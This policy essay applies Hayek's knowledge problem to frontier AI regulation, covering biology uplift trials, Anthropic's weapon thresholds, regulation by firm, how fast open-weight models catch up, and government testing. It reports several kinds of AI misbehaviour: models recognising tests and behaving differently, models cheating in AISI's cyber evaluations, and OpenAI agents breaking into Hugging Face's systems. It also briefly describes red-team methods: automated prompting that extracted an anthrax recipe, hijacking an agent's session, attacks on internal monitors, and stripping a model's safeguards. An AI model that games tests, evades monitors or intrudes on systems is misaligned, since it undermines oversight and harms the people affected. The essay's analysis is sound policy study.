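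The other measures mostly point to a modest benefit. In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. People with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 steps staff tracked. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that a model makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is rough, because they made it only after low completion rates had weakened the planned analyses.

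The trial also provides evidence about tacit knowledge. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because people learn sterile technique more easily by watching than by reading. Between weeks two and eight, people with models came to find them less helpful, while people without them became more confident that a model would have helped. But Hong and colleagues had expected the cell task to be hard for anyone without a mentor, and more than half of the internet group managed it, so tacit knowledge was a smaller barrier there than they had assumed.

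Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst case. A real attempt would be harder in one respect, because the trial did not require participants to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. But the participants were not very skilled with the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to one. Above all, the trial tested models from mid-2025, which developers have since replaced several times.

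### Better at answers than at experiments

Computer-based tests have produced very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of questions and exercises relevant to biological security. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts with internet access had completed four of the sets, and novices with models beat them on three. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not using the models as effectively as they could have.

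Anthropic had already seen a similar split in its own trials. In one, it gave people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and biodefence experts graded the plans. Participants with an unrestricted Claude model scored much higher and made far fewer critical mistakes than those with only the internet. In a small laboratory trial in 2024, however, Anthropic found no sign of uplift among eight participants, who all did surprisingly well at some fairly basic procedures. Even for planning, results have changed over time, since a similarly designed experiment in 2023 had found no significant difference.

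These findings are compatible, because people can get better answers from a model and still fail at the laboratory work. An official who read only Zhang and colleagues would probably overestimate the danger from beginners, and one who read only Hong and colleagues might underestimate the danger from people who already have laboratory skills. Neither team studied an experienced attacker.

### Anthropic's two thresholds

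The laboratory trial ended in August 2025 and the results came out in February 2026. A developer that releases a new model every couple of months cannot wait that long, so it must judge each one on evidence it can gather faster. Anthropic reports these judgements in system cards, the documents it publishes with each new model. It uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, obtain and use existing weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons of this kind. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

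In September 2026, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the version of the model with looser safeguards for vetted users. The general public gets the same model with stricter safeguards, under the name Fable. Anthropic says it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether the model passes the lower threshold, and treats it as if it does. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 in two long virology exercises, and Anthropic regards anything above 0.80 as notable. On a test of practical virology questions it scored 0.58, while the experts who took the test averaged 0.22.

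For the higher threshold, Anthropic relied mostly on experts' opinions. Biologists who tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model gave its help a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert has given any of the company's models the top score, which means help comparable to a world-leading expert's. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 because it rarely has new ideas, accepts weak plans too readily, sometimes misreports earlier research, and makes errors that only an expert would catch.

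One exercise partly counts against this conclusion. Five teams, each with access to the model, had 16 hours to work out how to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher on average, but the graders could not reliably tell which teams had specialists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. This suggests that the model can supply a good deal of specialist knowledge, though not that it can replace a world-leading expert.

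Anthropic had been less sure about an earlier model, Mythos 5. When it released that model in June, it called its decision on CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic hedges its judgements even for models nearer the bottom of the scale. It thought Claude Sonnet 5 could give limited help to people who lacked the ability to make such weapons, but noted some uncertainty.

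In November, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes some of the evidence from the model's system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but complains that Anthropic has not said what score would have changed it. He also doubts that the method will catch a sudden jump in ability before it happens.

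### What "cannot rule out" means

Anthropic first applied its stricter safeguards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because the model had done well enough in tests that the company "could no longer confidently rule out" that it could help a person with basic scientific training make a weapon. The company had not established that the model could do so. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* cites a 2026 industry report which found that several other developers had added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models might help novices make chemical or biological weapons. In August 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyberattack abilities.

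This standard reverses the burden of proof. Suppose a developer decides to restrict any model that at least doubles a novice's chance of success, and its best evidence is the pooled estimate by Hong and colleagues, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. If the developer restricts a model only once somebody has shown that much uplift, the model is not restricted, because the bottom of the range is far below 2. If the developer restricts a model unless somebody has ruled out that much uplift, the model needs safeguards, because the top of the range is above 2. If a larger trial gave the same estimate with a range of, say, 1.2 to 1.7, the model would not be restricted under either rule.

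Under "cannot rule out", ignorance counts against the model. An official applying the standard would need to know less than one who had to prove danger, and the developer, which is better placed to find out, would have a reason to pay for a bigger trial. But nobody can rule anything out completely, and the word "confidently" leaves open how sure a developer has to be. A developer that sets a low bar can declare a model safe on thin evidence, while one that sets a very high bar will restrict almost everything, even for users who mean no harm.

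Anthropic has a lot of room for judgment in applying the higher threshold, CB-2. It decided that neither Mythos 5 nor Mythos 5.1 reaches the threshold, but as a precaution it gave both models wider biology safeguards than it had given weaker models.

### Facts held elsewhere

An official who could measure capability and uplift perfectly would still need to find out a lot more, including some of the everyday, local information that Hayek thought central offices handle badly.

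To judge a safeguard, a regulator has to know which traffic it runs on as well as how well it resists attack. A tester can measure resistance by attacking a filter and counting how often the attack succeeds. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on traffic from its contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 risk report. Attacking the filter would not have revealed the gap, because nothing was wrong with the filter itself, and finding the gap required knowing which traffic was routed through it.

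A developer has only partial knowledge of who might misuse its model. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, fraud and biological misuse. Five of the cases concerned biology, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. In one, a researcher asked Claude to help draft a grant proposal for making the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible and dangerous. Scientists do such work to develop vaccines, and Anthropic did not allege that any of the researchers meant harm. It blocked the request and banned the accounts. It also found that the researchers were using an outside service that bypassed its regional restrictions and passed rejected requests to another company's model.

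The proposal would read the same whatever the researcher intended, so better filters would not have settled the question. Somebody who knew the laboratory, its funders and its past work might have. Anthropic itself says that governments know things about attackers' plans and intentions that developers don't. This part of the knowledge really is scattered. The company can see the request and an intelligence service may know the person, but neither can judge the case well until one tells the other.

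Knowledge about defences is even more scattered. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center trace the danger to a combination of frontier models, biological data and biotechnology manufacturing, each useful by itself. Instructions do little harm if their owner can't buy the materials. If a large DNA supplier stopped checking its orders, every model that can help a novice would become more dangerous, and testing the models would not reveal the change.

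A model's users hold most of the knowledge about the benefits of leaving it unrestricted. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards passed certain requests in biology and other risky fields to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and says that they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about two months later the company cut the biology blocks by roughly 85% to reduce false alarms, but still barred work in areas such as virology and toxicology.

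Critics of regulation can fairly cite this episode. The company's first guess was much too strict, and the company corrected it faster than most legislatures could have acted. But the number of blocked requests is a poor measure of the harm a restriction does. A blocked homework question and a blocked experiment on a new vaccine each add one to the count, and only the people who asked know what they lost.

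*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how organisations that do biomedical research can apply for the version with looser safeguards. Hayek wrote that society can use local knowledge if the person who has it actively cooperates, and an application form is a modest way of getting that cooperation. But Anthropic cannot learn from the form what a scientist who never applied would have discovered.

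### Why developers are unsure about their own models

Even the developer often does not know what its own model can do. Engineers train a model on enormous amounts of text and other data rather than programming each ability, and then have to find out what it has learned. CFG's *AI governance challenges part 1*, from a European think tank, describes such models as grown rather than built, and compares their evaluators to children on an Easter egg hunt who don't know how many eggs there are.

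A test can show that a model has an ability much more easily than it can show that it lacks one. CFG gives the example of a hundred tests for lying. A single lie shows that the model can lie, but if it never lies, the tester has learned only about those hundred situations. If a model lies in 3% of conversations, a hundred tests chosen at random will miss it about one time in twenty. If it lies in one conversation in ten thousand, a hundred tests will miss it 99% of the time, but a million users with one conversation each would encounter about a hundred lies. In practice the odds are worse, because users have conversations that no tester would have thought of.

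Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that developers discover some of a model's abilities only after a million people have used it. For example, two researchers found a harmless quirk in early versions of ChatGPT that OpenAI had not expected. When a user asked it to repeat the word "SolidGoldMagikarp", it replied with a definition of "distribute".

Experience with one model is also an unreliable guide to the next. Models mostly improve gradually as developers make them larger, but CFG notes that some abilities, such as answering questions in Farsi, appeared suddenly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists such sudden changes as a limitation of its assessment of whether models might act against their developer's wishes. It also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently than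 it would in ordinary use.

Once models score near the top of an evaluation, it can no longer measure further improvement. Anthropic said in the August risk report that it was less confident than before in its judgement of an unreleased model, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", Axios reported. Those tests concerned the automation of research rather than weapons. Anthropic also plans to drop a biology test of whether a model can design DNA fragments that would get past suppliers' checks, since a good score may not mean that the design would work in a living cell.

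Better access to the company's documents would not necessarily help. In May 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published a review of part of an earlier Anthropic risk report, having seen material that was not public. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. In its original review, METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, though it did not find that the risk was high.

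### When nobody has the answer

A law that requires a developer to disclose its model's dangerous capabilities will produce a list of only those the developer has found. Nobody knows about the rest yet, so a regulator can't learn about them by gathering scattered knowledge. Somebody will have to run experiments to find them.

Critics and advocates of regulation disagree about what sort of experiment it should be. The Adam Smith Institute considers ignorance the best reason to leave AI alone, because the market is itself a process of experiment in which people find out what a technology can do and which of those things anybody wants. Depp's claim that dangers emerge through use leads to the same conclusion. This account explains well how people learn what a model is useful for. Through the same process, they will also find abilities that nobody thought to test for, since, as Kirzner argued,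 people cannot search for knowledge they do not know they lack.

Advocates of testing answer that discovering some facts in this way would do too much harm. If people learn that a model can guide a novice through making a virus only when a novice makes one, they learn it too late. The advocates want developers to look for such abilities before release. Zhang and colleagues call for ongoing trials of how people perform when using models, alongside the usual benchmarks. Hong and colleagues conclude that policy on biological risk must rely on repeated tests in physical laboratories rather than a single fixed verdict.

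Learning from use is dangerous, and it is also a poor way to measure uplift. Hong and colleagues needed a second group without models, and ordinary use provides no such group. Most customers also use a version with filters, so their experience reveals little about what the underlying model could do if someone stole it or got past the filters. And people who succeed in misusing a model have good reason to keep quiet about it.

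The market is also unlikely to pay for the missing comparison. A trial of this kind benefits everyone who might catch the virus, and no customer benefits more than any other. Hong and colleagues got the money for their trial from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, and Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics. Developers evidently have some reason to pay, but a company that expected an unwelcome answer would have less.

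The case for required testing is therefore strongest where somebody can state the question in advance, such as whether a model helps novices do a known type of laboratory work. Kirzner's objection has little force there, because everybody concerned knows what they do not know. It has much more force against the idea that testing can certify a model as safe in general, a point many supporters of regulation accept. CFG argues that governments should supplement tests with other measures, such as liability rules.

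A testing law would also have to cope with tests that stop being useful. If a legislature had required the test of DNA fragments, the law would now require a measurement that Anthropic itself no longer trusts. The legislature could instead let developers choose the tests, but then each company would decide how its own product is examined.

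## Does it help that only a few firms build frontier models?

Even if officials cannot tell in advance which models are dangerous, they can find out who is building the most capable ones. Training a frontier model takes so much money and computing power that few firms attempt it. Supporters of regulation argue that this makes the knowledge problem manageable, because a regulator could question all the relevant firms in one meeting, whereas a central planner would need information from every factory and shop in the country.

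*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) made an early case for rules of this kind. Its 24 contributors came from universities, think tanks, law and the AI industry, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The paper proposed giving governments "visibility" into frontier development by requiring developers to report on their work, auditing them and protecting employees who disclose safety problems. It warned that regulators who do not understand an industry may choose the wrong targets or make rules that backfire. Free-market critics say much the same, but the paper concludes that officials should collect the information they lack.

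They also say their plan depends on capable models needing large resources, which makes frontier AI easier to regulate. If "millions of actors" could build such models rather than "a handful", governments might do better to regulate how people use them and to defend against dangerous uses. Anderljung and Korinek (2024), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, expected that the computing power for a frontier model would soon cost upward of hundreds of millions of dollars, so the rules would probably apply to "only the handful of well-resourced companies" able to pay.

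The argument also appeals to people who distrust regulators. Dean Ball wrote *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) while at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, and soon afterwards went to work on AI policy at the White House. He opposes a central AI agency and borrows Hayek's distinction between institutions that follow general procedures and those that pursue a particular goal. But he calls frontier development "relatively legible to the law", because so few firms do it that the state could follow it without a massive increase in its own capacity. He doubts that the state could do this for the many smaller developers who soon gain the same capabilities.

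### How few firms, and how much they spend

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten frontier developers in the United States and put the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Two years earlier, Anderljung and colleagues had put it at tens of millions. The research group Epoch AI now tracks the five largest developers, which its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. OpenAI's president has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, though that includes running models as well as training them.

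Epoch AI, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five largest developers together probably used less than half. Much of the rest went to smaller developers, to running open-weight models and to tasks such as recommending videos. Ownership is more concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of this computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. A regulator who wanted to know whether a newcomer was renting enough chips to train a frontier model could start by asking these five owners.

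The leading developers' share of the world's computing power may also grow. In one of Epoch AI's illustrations, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of it, expand a third faster than the total, and have about 80% within five years.

Even outsiders can learn a good deal about so few firms. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres could draw 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. From this, Epoch AI estimated that the company was using the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, with a 90% range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending gave 1.64 million. For Anthropic, Epoch AI had to start from OpenAI's estimate of its rival's capacity, given in a memo to OpenAI's investors, and allow for possible bias. An official with the legal power to ask for the figure could get it from Anthropic directly. But these figures measure only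 the firms' size, and nobody can work out from a company's electricity supply whether its models can help a novice make a virus.

### What a shorter list does for a test

Knowing where to look helps officials even when they have no better way of recognising danger. Suppose, for example, that a test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. Developers release 200 models in a year, of which four are dangerous. On average the test flags 3.6 of the dangerous models and 19.6 of the 196 harmless ones. If officials restricted every flagged model, only about 16% of the models they restricted would be dangerous.

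Now suppose that the official tests only the 20 models that come from the largest developers, and that the same four dangerous models are among them. The test still flags 3.6 dangerous models but only 1.6 harmless ones, and about 69% of the flags are right. In general,

share of flags that are right = c × d / (c × d + w × (n − d)),

where n is the number of models tested, d is the number of dangerous ones among them, c is the share of dangerous models that the test catches, and w is the share of harmless models that it wrongly flags. Cutting n has much the same effect as cutting w. To do as well with all 200 models, the official would need a test that wrongly flagged about 0.8% of harmless models instead of 10%. The official also has about five flags to follow up instead of 23, and can afford to check each with something slower and more reliable.

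This weakens the claim that a regulator can only guess. The regulator is still guessing, but is much more likely to be right, because the most capable models tend to come from the developers with the most resources. That is a general fact, and Hayek accepted that experts might have that kind of knowledge.

The improvement depends on the dangerous models being in the smaller group. If two of the four are outside it, the test flags on average 1.8 dangerous models and 1.8 harmless ones among the 20, so half the flags are right, which is still far better than 16%. But the official now catches fewer than half of the dangerous models, because two of them were never examined, and can't tell this from the test results. A regulator that concentrates on a few firms gets fewer false alarms but risks missing dangerous models built elsewhere.

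### Rules for firms instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan use the small number of developers to simplify the law. Under entity-based regulation, rules apply to a developer as a firm, not to each of its models or their uses. In their sample statute, a firm becomes a "covered frontier developer" if it spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, on research into general-purpose models meant to match or surpass typical human reasoning. The amount is illustrative. The law can then impose duties across the firm's whole business, including its small models, the models it uses only in-house, its vetting of staff and its protection of research secrets.

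Ball and Ramakrishnan think that an AI developer is more like a bank than a drug company. Once a drug company has shipped a medicine, little that happens at the company can make that batch more dangerous, so American law mostly regulates the product. A failure in a bank's own procedures can quickly make a safe product risky, so the law regulates many banks as institutions. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine an AI developer with two models, one a highly capable agent that knows no dangerous biology, the other much weaker but trained on some of the relevant data. Neither is very alarming alone, so a regulator who examined them one at a time could miss the danger of using them together.

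The approach reduces what officials need to know in two ways. They can decide which firms to cover using a spending figure that the firm's accountants can supply, without knowing what any model can do. (The more familiar compute thresholds depend on how a firm trained a particular model.) The law also doesn't have to define a "new" model, which is difficult when, as Ball notes, developers change their models almost every week. A covered firm could instead report at regular intervals which major capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found, and how it had looked for them. The law could also require the firm to disclose any decision it made between reports that was likely to bring a big jump in capability.

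Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger also has the advantage of covering a firm whatever it finds out about its models. If a firm's duties began only when one of its models turned out to be dangerous, the firm would have a reason not to look for dangers. They think learning about the risks is arguably the main task of such a law for now. They leave open how heavy its demands should be, which could range from simple disclosure to the constant inspections that nuclear power plants undergo.

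A firm might try to avoid regulation by dividing its research among subsidiaries that each spend $900 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways of treating related companies as one, and that so few firms can claim to be at the frontier that the split would be obvious. This is a good answer, but it would not work in an industry with thousands of firms, because no official could remember which ones belonged on the list.

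### Hayek's halfway house

Hayek did not much like industries run by a few firms acting together. His 1945 essay describes a "halfway house" between central planning and competition, in which the state delegates planning to "organized industries, or, in other words, monopoly". He says many people talk about this arrangement but few like it when they see it. He doesn't elaborate in the essay, and his subject was who plans production, not safety rules. But the remark also applies if officials who lack expertise use the industry's concentration by letting the leading developers agree on the rules for everyone.

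Anderljung and Korinek accept that industry has far more technical expertise than any regulator. They conclude that developers of the riskiest systems should have to show that a model is safe enough, as aircraft makers do, while officials probe the evidence. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who favours open models, is more pessimistic. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he argues that licensing would give a few companies full use of the most powerful models and leave everyone else with whatever restricted service those companies chose to offer. The companies would then know more than even the governments that were supposed to control them.

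Anderljung and colleagues list centralization and capture among the risks of their own proposal. Ball also worries about other lobbies. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies may all lose business to AI, and a single agency with power over every frontier developer would give them one place to apply pressure. They might, for example, ask it to require that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with their work. Ball would rather have several private bodies compete to oversee developers, under government supervision. So although a few firms are easy to find, whether one central office should regulate them remains an open question.

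Concentration is also a problem for those who defend the market. In 2023 the economist Daron Acemoglu, writing for Project Syndicate, pointed out that Hayek's case rests on decentralization. He saw generative AI as controlled by Google and Microsoft, two companies "very much in the business of centralizing information", and could easily imagine a large share of humanity getting its information from the same model. Such a market can't be presumed to make good use of scattered knowledge. Acemoglu still wants decentralization, but thinks it may now require turning Hayek's argument "on its head – or at least on its side" and embracing regulation.

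Critics of regulation need to answer this point, because they cannot assume that everything Hayek said about tens of thousands of tin buyers also applies to five developers. But Hayek valued competition because nobody can predict its results, and competition in AI has been unpredictable so far. Anthropic, which Acemoglu's article does not mention, raised its annualized revenue from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Customers also still use what they know about their own work to decide what to do with the models.

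Acemoglu's argument also fits badly with the safety advocates' reply, although both support regulation. The harms he has in mind include monopoly, online outrage and echo chambers, and his remedy is an industry with more independent firms. But a safety regulator has an easier job when there are fewer firms. Breaking up the leading developers would give it more firms to watch, and an agency that relied on there being only a few would have some reason to keep newcomers out. Anderljung and Korinek recognise this problem, and want governments to subsidise smaller developers and use antitrust law against the larger ones while regulating frontier AI.

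### Few firms, many people who know things

Although only a few firms build frontier models, the relevant knowledge is spread among many people within them. Hayek remarks on how much anybody has to learn in a job after finishing their theoretical training, and this is surely true of AI engineers. One engineer may know that a safeguard weakens when users write in Welsh, and another may know that a team skipped a test to meet a deadline. The gap that left Anthropic's contractor traffic unfiltered for nearly a year was within a single company. Visiting a firm's head office may not help an inspector discover such facts.

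But a firm, unlike an economy, already has people whose job is to put these facts together. To decide sensibly whether to release a model, its managers have to ask the staff who built and tested it. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest rules that might make them ask more carefully, such as requiring a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board, or independent auditors for the riskiest decisions. The whistleblower protections that Anderljung and colleagues propose would give officials another way to learn facts that managers have missed or hidden. With several rival developers, officials can also compare what each reports about similar models.

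These methods can gather what somebody in the firm is able and willing to say. They should work well for the skipped test, but they will work less well for an experienced engineer's sense that a model is behaving oddly, which is tacit knowledge and may never get into a report.

Much of the knowledge is outside the firms, among the more than a billion people who use AI. Anderljung and Korinek give the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Researchers had been using it widely for nine months before anyone discovered how much better it did when asked to think step by step. Users can also get more out of a model by training it further on specialised data. Even a developer that tests its model thoroughly before release can use only the methods known at the time.

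Concentration partly helps when people use models through a developer's own service, because the service can record what users ask for and so collect evidence of their experiments in one place. This puts the developer in much the same position as Walmart's headquarters in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's account. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that developers follow how customers build on their models and regularly repeat a light version of the risk assessment, perhaps every three months, to take account of new techniques. But developers can seldom tell from the records what a user intends.

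People can use an open-weight model without leaving any records with its developer. Ball notes that developers often cannot monitor how these models are used, and that anyone who has the parameters can remove the safeguards, frequently with very little computing power. Anderljung and Korinek cite a study in which researchers stripped the safety filters from one of Meta's models for less than $200.

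### How long the frontier stays ahead

Anderljung and colleagues knew that capabilities would not stay with the firms that first developed them, because using a trained model costs far less than making one. They collected examples of how fast capabilities could spread. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the parameters of its LLaMa model, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. Stanford researchers then spent less than $600 turning LLaMa into a weaker imitation of ChatGPT.

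Several groups now measure how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the lag on its general capability index had averaged four months since January. Its collection of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes an October 2025 estimate of about three months and an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for cyberattack abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, and found it four to seven months behind in cyber abilities. AISI's earlier internal tests had found a gap of six to ten months. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, thought GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model when it came out, but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

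The size of the gap depends on the measure. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers may be tuning their models to the tests they can see. The analysis also found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, so the estimates do not show it narrowing steadily. But they all put the lag at less than a year. According to Epoch AI, models that run on a consumer graphics card also catch up with the frontier within about a year.

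Training gets cheaper as well. Ball expects the cost of any capability to fall to about a tenth within roughly 12 months, as developers find more efficient methods and computing power gets cheaper. If that rate held for training, a capability that cost $1 billion to create would cost $100 million a year later and $1 million after three years. Howard pointed out in 2023 that each of the world's 2,000 largest companies could afford $100 million, since even the smallest had annual revenue of $7 billion.

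Staying at the frontier costs more each year because the frontier keeps advancing, but the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability, including a dangerous one, falls. If a model becomes dangerous when it can guide a novice through making a virus, then the first such model will probably come from one of a handful of firms, and a regulator who watches those firms will be watching the right ones. A year later, the twentieth such model could come from almost anywhere. In the example of the 200 models, the four dangerous ones start out among the 20, but they do not remain the only dangerous ones for long.

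Supporters of regulation can point out that open-weight models also come from a small number of developers. Millions of people can copy and modify a model, but somebody has to train it first. Howard expected that volunteers might pool their gaming computers to train large models, but the leading developers have moved to ever larger data centres. This concentration is less helpful to an American regulator, because the leading open-weight developers Z.ai and DeepSeek are Chinese. A spending trigger might also miss firms that are only a few months behind. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, so they may well have much less to spend. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that a voluntary White House framework for reviewing cyber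 risks applied to certain closed models but, so far, not to open ones.

### What a preview is worth

Ball responds that diffusion makes the frontier more worth watching. A government that studies the most advanced models gets a "preview" of what far more people, including criminals, will soon be able to do. It can use the time to prepare, for instance by warning hospitals about a new kind of cyberattack or asking DNA suppliers to check their orders more carefully. On this view, a regulator can do some good without stopping a capability from spreading.

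Whether the preview is long enough depends on how fast officials and others can act on it. Suppose they need two months to test a new capability, one month to agree on what the results mean, and six months to get defences in place. If they start only when an open-weight model has the capability, people are exposed for nine months. If they start four months earlier, when a closed model with the capability comes out, the exposure lasts five months. If the developer also gives officials access to that model two months before release, it falls to three. A preview too short to prevent all the harm can therefore still be worth having.

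Some kinds of knowledge take longer than four months to get. The results of the Boston laboratory trial came out about six months after it ended. If open-weight models lag by four months in biology too, they would have caught up with the tested models before the results came out. In cyber security, defenders can have much less time. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, another open-weight model from Z.ai, had produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that the narrower gap leaves defenders less time to prepare.

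The preview can also mislead officials. If a frontier developer leaves dangerous biology out of its training data, officials who test that model will find little to worry about, but someone else can then train an open-weight model on the omitted material. To anticipate this, officials would have to test what a model could do after such training, as well as what it does at release.

Howard would rely less on officials. If the best models were open, far more specialists could use them to look for threats and repair weaknesses, as already happens with open-source software. The Next Web reported that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, which gives this argument some support. The argument is Hayekian because the people who run a system usually know its weak points better than a ministry does. But defenders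 need time as well as knowledge. A hospital cannot replace its software as fast as a criminal can change tactics, and a model cannot by itself produce a stock of vaccine.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules for the largest developers will not be enough if very dangerous capabilities spread widely. They have no "very good answer" for what should happen behind the frontier. Strict controls on who may possess or use a powerful model would threaten personal liberty, and might fail anyway without close cooperation between countries. They would invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, partly by using frontier models. They would also keep the rules for frontier firms, since new kinds of danger are still likely to appear at those firms first. Those rules can help only if a government examines the firms' models early and understands what it finds before the capability has spread.

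## How much have governments managed to find out?

Officials have learned a good deal about frontier models since 2023, including some things the developers did not know. That counts against the claim that a regulator can only guess. But officials have relied mostly on access that developers gave voluntarily, and they know far more about the models they have tested than about what goes on inside the firms.

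### Britain's testers

AISI, Britain's testing institute, is part of the government's technology department. It has more than 100 technical staff, up from just over 30 in May 2024, and a budget of £66 million a year. Developers let it test leading models before release. By December 2025 it had evaluated over 30 models, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

Some AISI staff spend their days trying to make models misbehave. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of them asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. It refused, so they sent it thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's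 Gemini. It tells the developers, who try to fix the gaps and report back.

In these cases a government body found something the developer had missed, though only in a limited sense. Every developer knows that determined people can sometimes get round a filter, but may not know which method will work until somebody finds one. Safeguards have become harder to beat. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. AISI's experts took about 10 minutes to find a general way past the first model's biological safeguards, and more than seven hours to find one for the second.

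A clearer case came in 2025, when testers at CAISI, the American testing centre, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. The flaws looked harmless at first because other protections kept them from being exploited. But when the testers combined them with a trick that hijacked the model itself, they could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them. The attack required knowledge of both ordinary software security and AI models, and the government's team combined the two before the company did.

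AISI also measures what models can do. In spring 2026 it found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could carry out a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network much faster than a skilled human hacker, who would need about 20 hours. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, which it withheld from the public because it feared the model would find and exploit weaknesses in networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the announcement.

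Officials who can test models' cyberattack abilities don't have to guess at them. These tests are fast because they run entirely on computers, whereas a laboratory trial of novices takes months. But AISI has had to revise its view of its methods. In 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, and that they could do more when testers gave them more computing power.

It is less clear how much AISI knows about how developers build their models. The Star reports that AISI's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained, while AISI claims "privileged access" to developers' approaches. Both could be true if the firms discuss their methods in general terms but withhold the details. In July 2026 AISI described attacking the monitors that frontier developers use to watch AI systems inside their own companies, which is about as much access to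 developers' internal systems as any government tester has publicly reported.

AISI shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, and it published its first overall analysis of its results after two years of testing. This secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge how much the government knows, but it does not mean that the government knows little. The knowledge problem concerns what decision-makers can find out, whether or not they publish it.

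### The American centre

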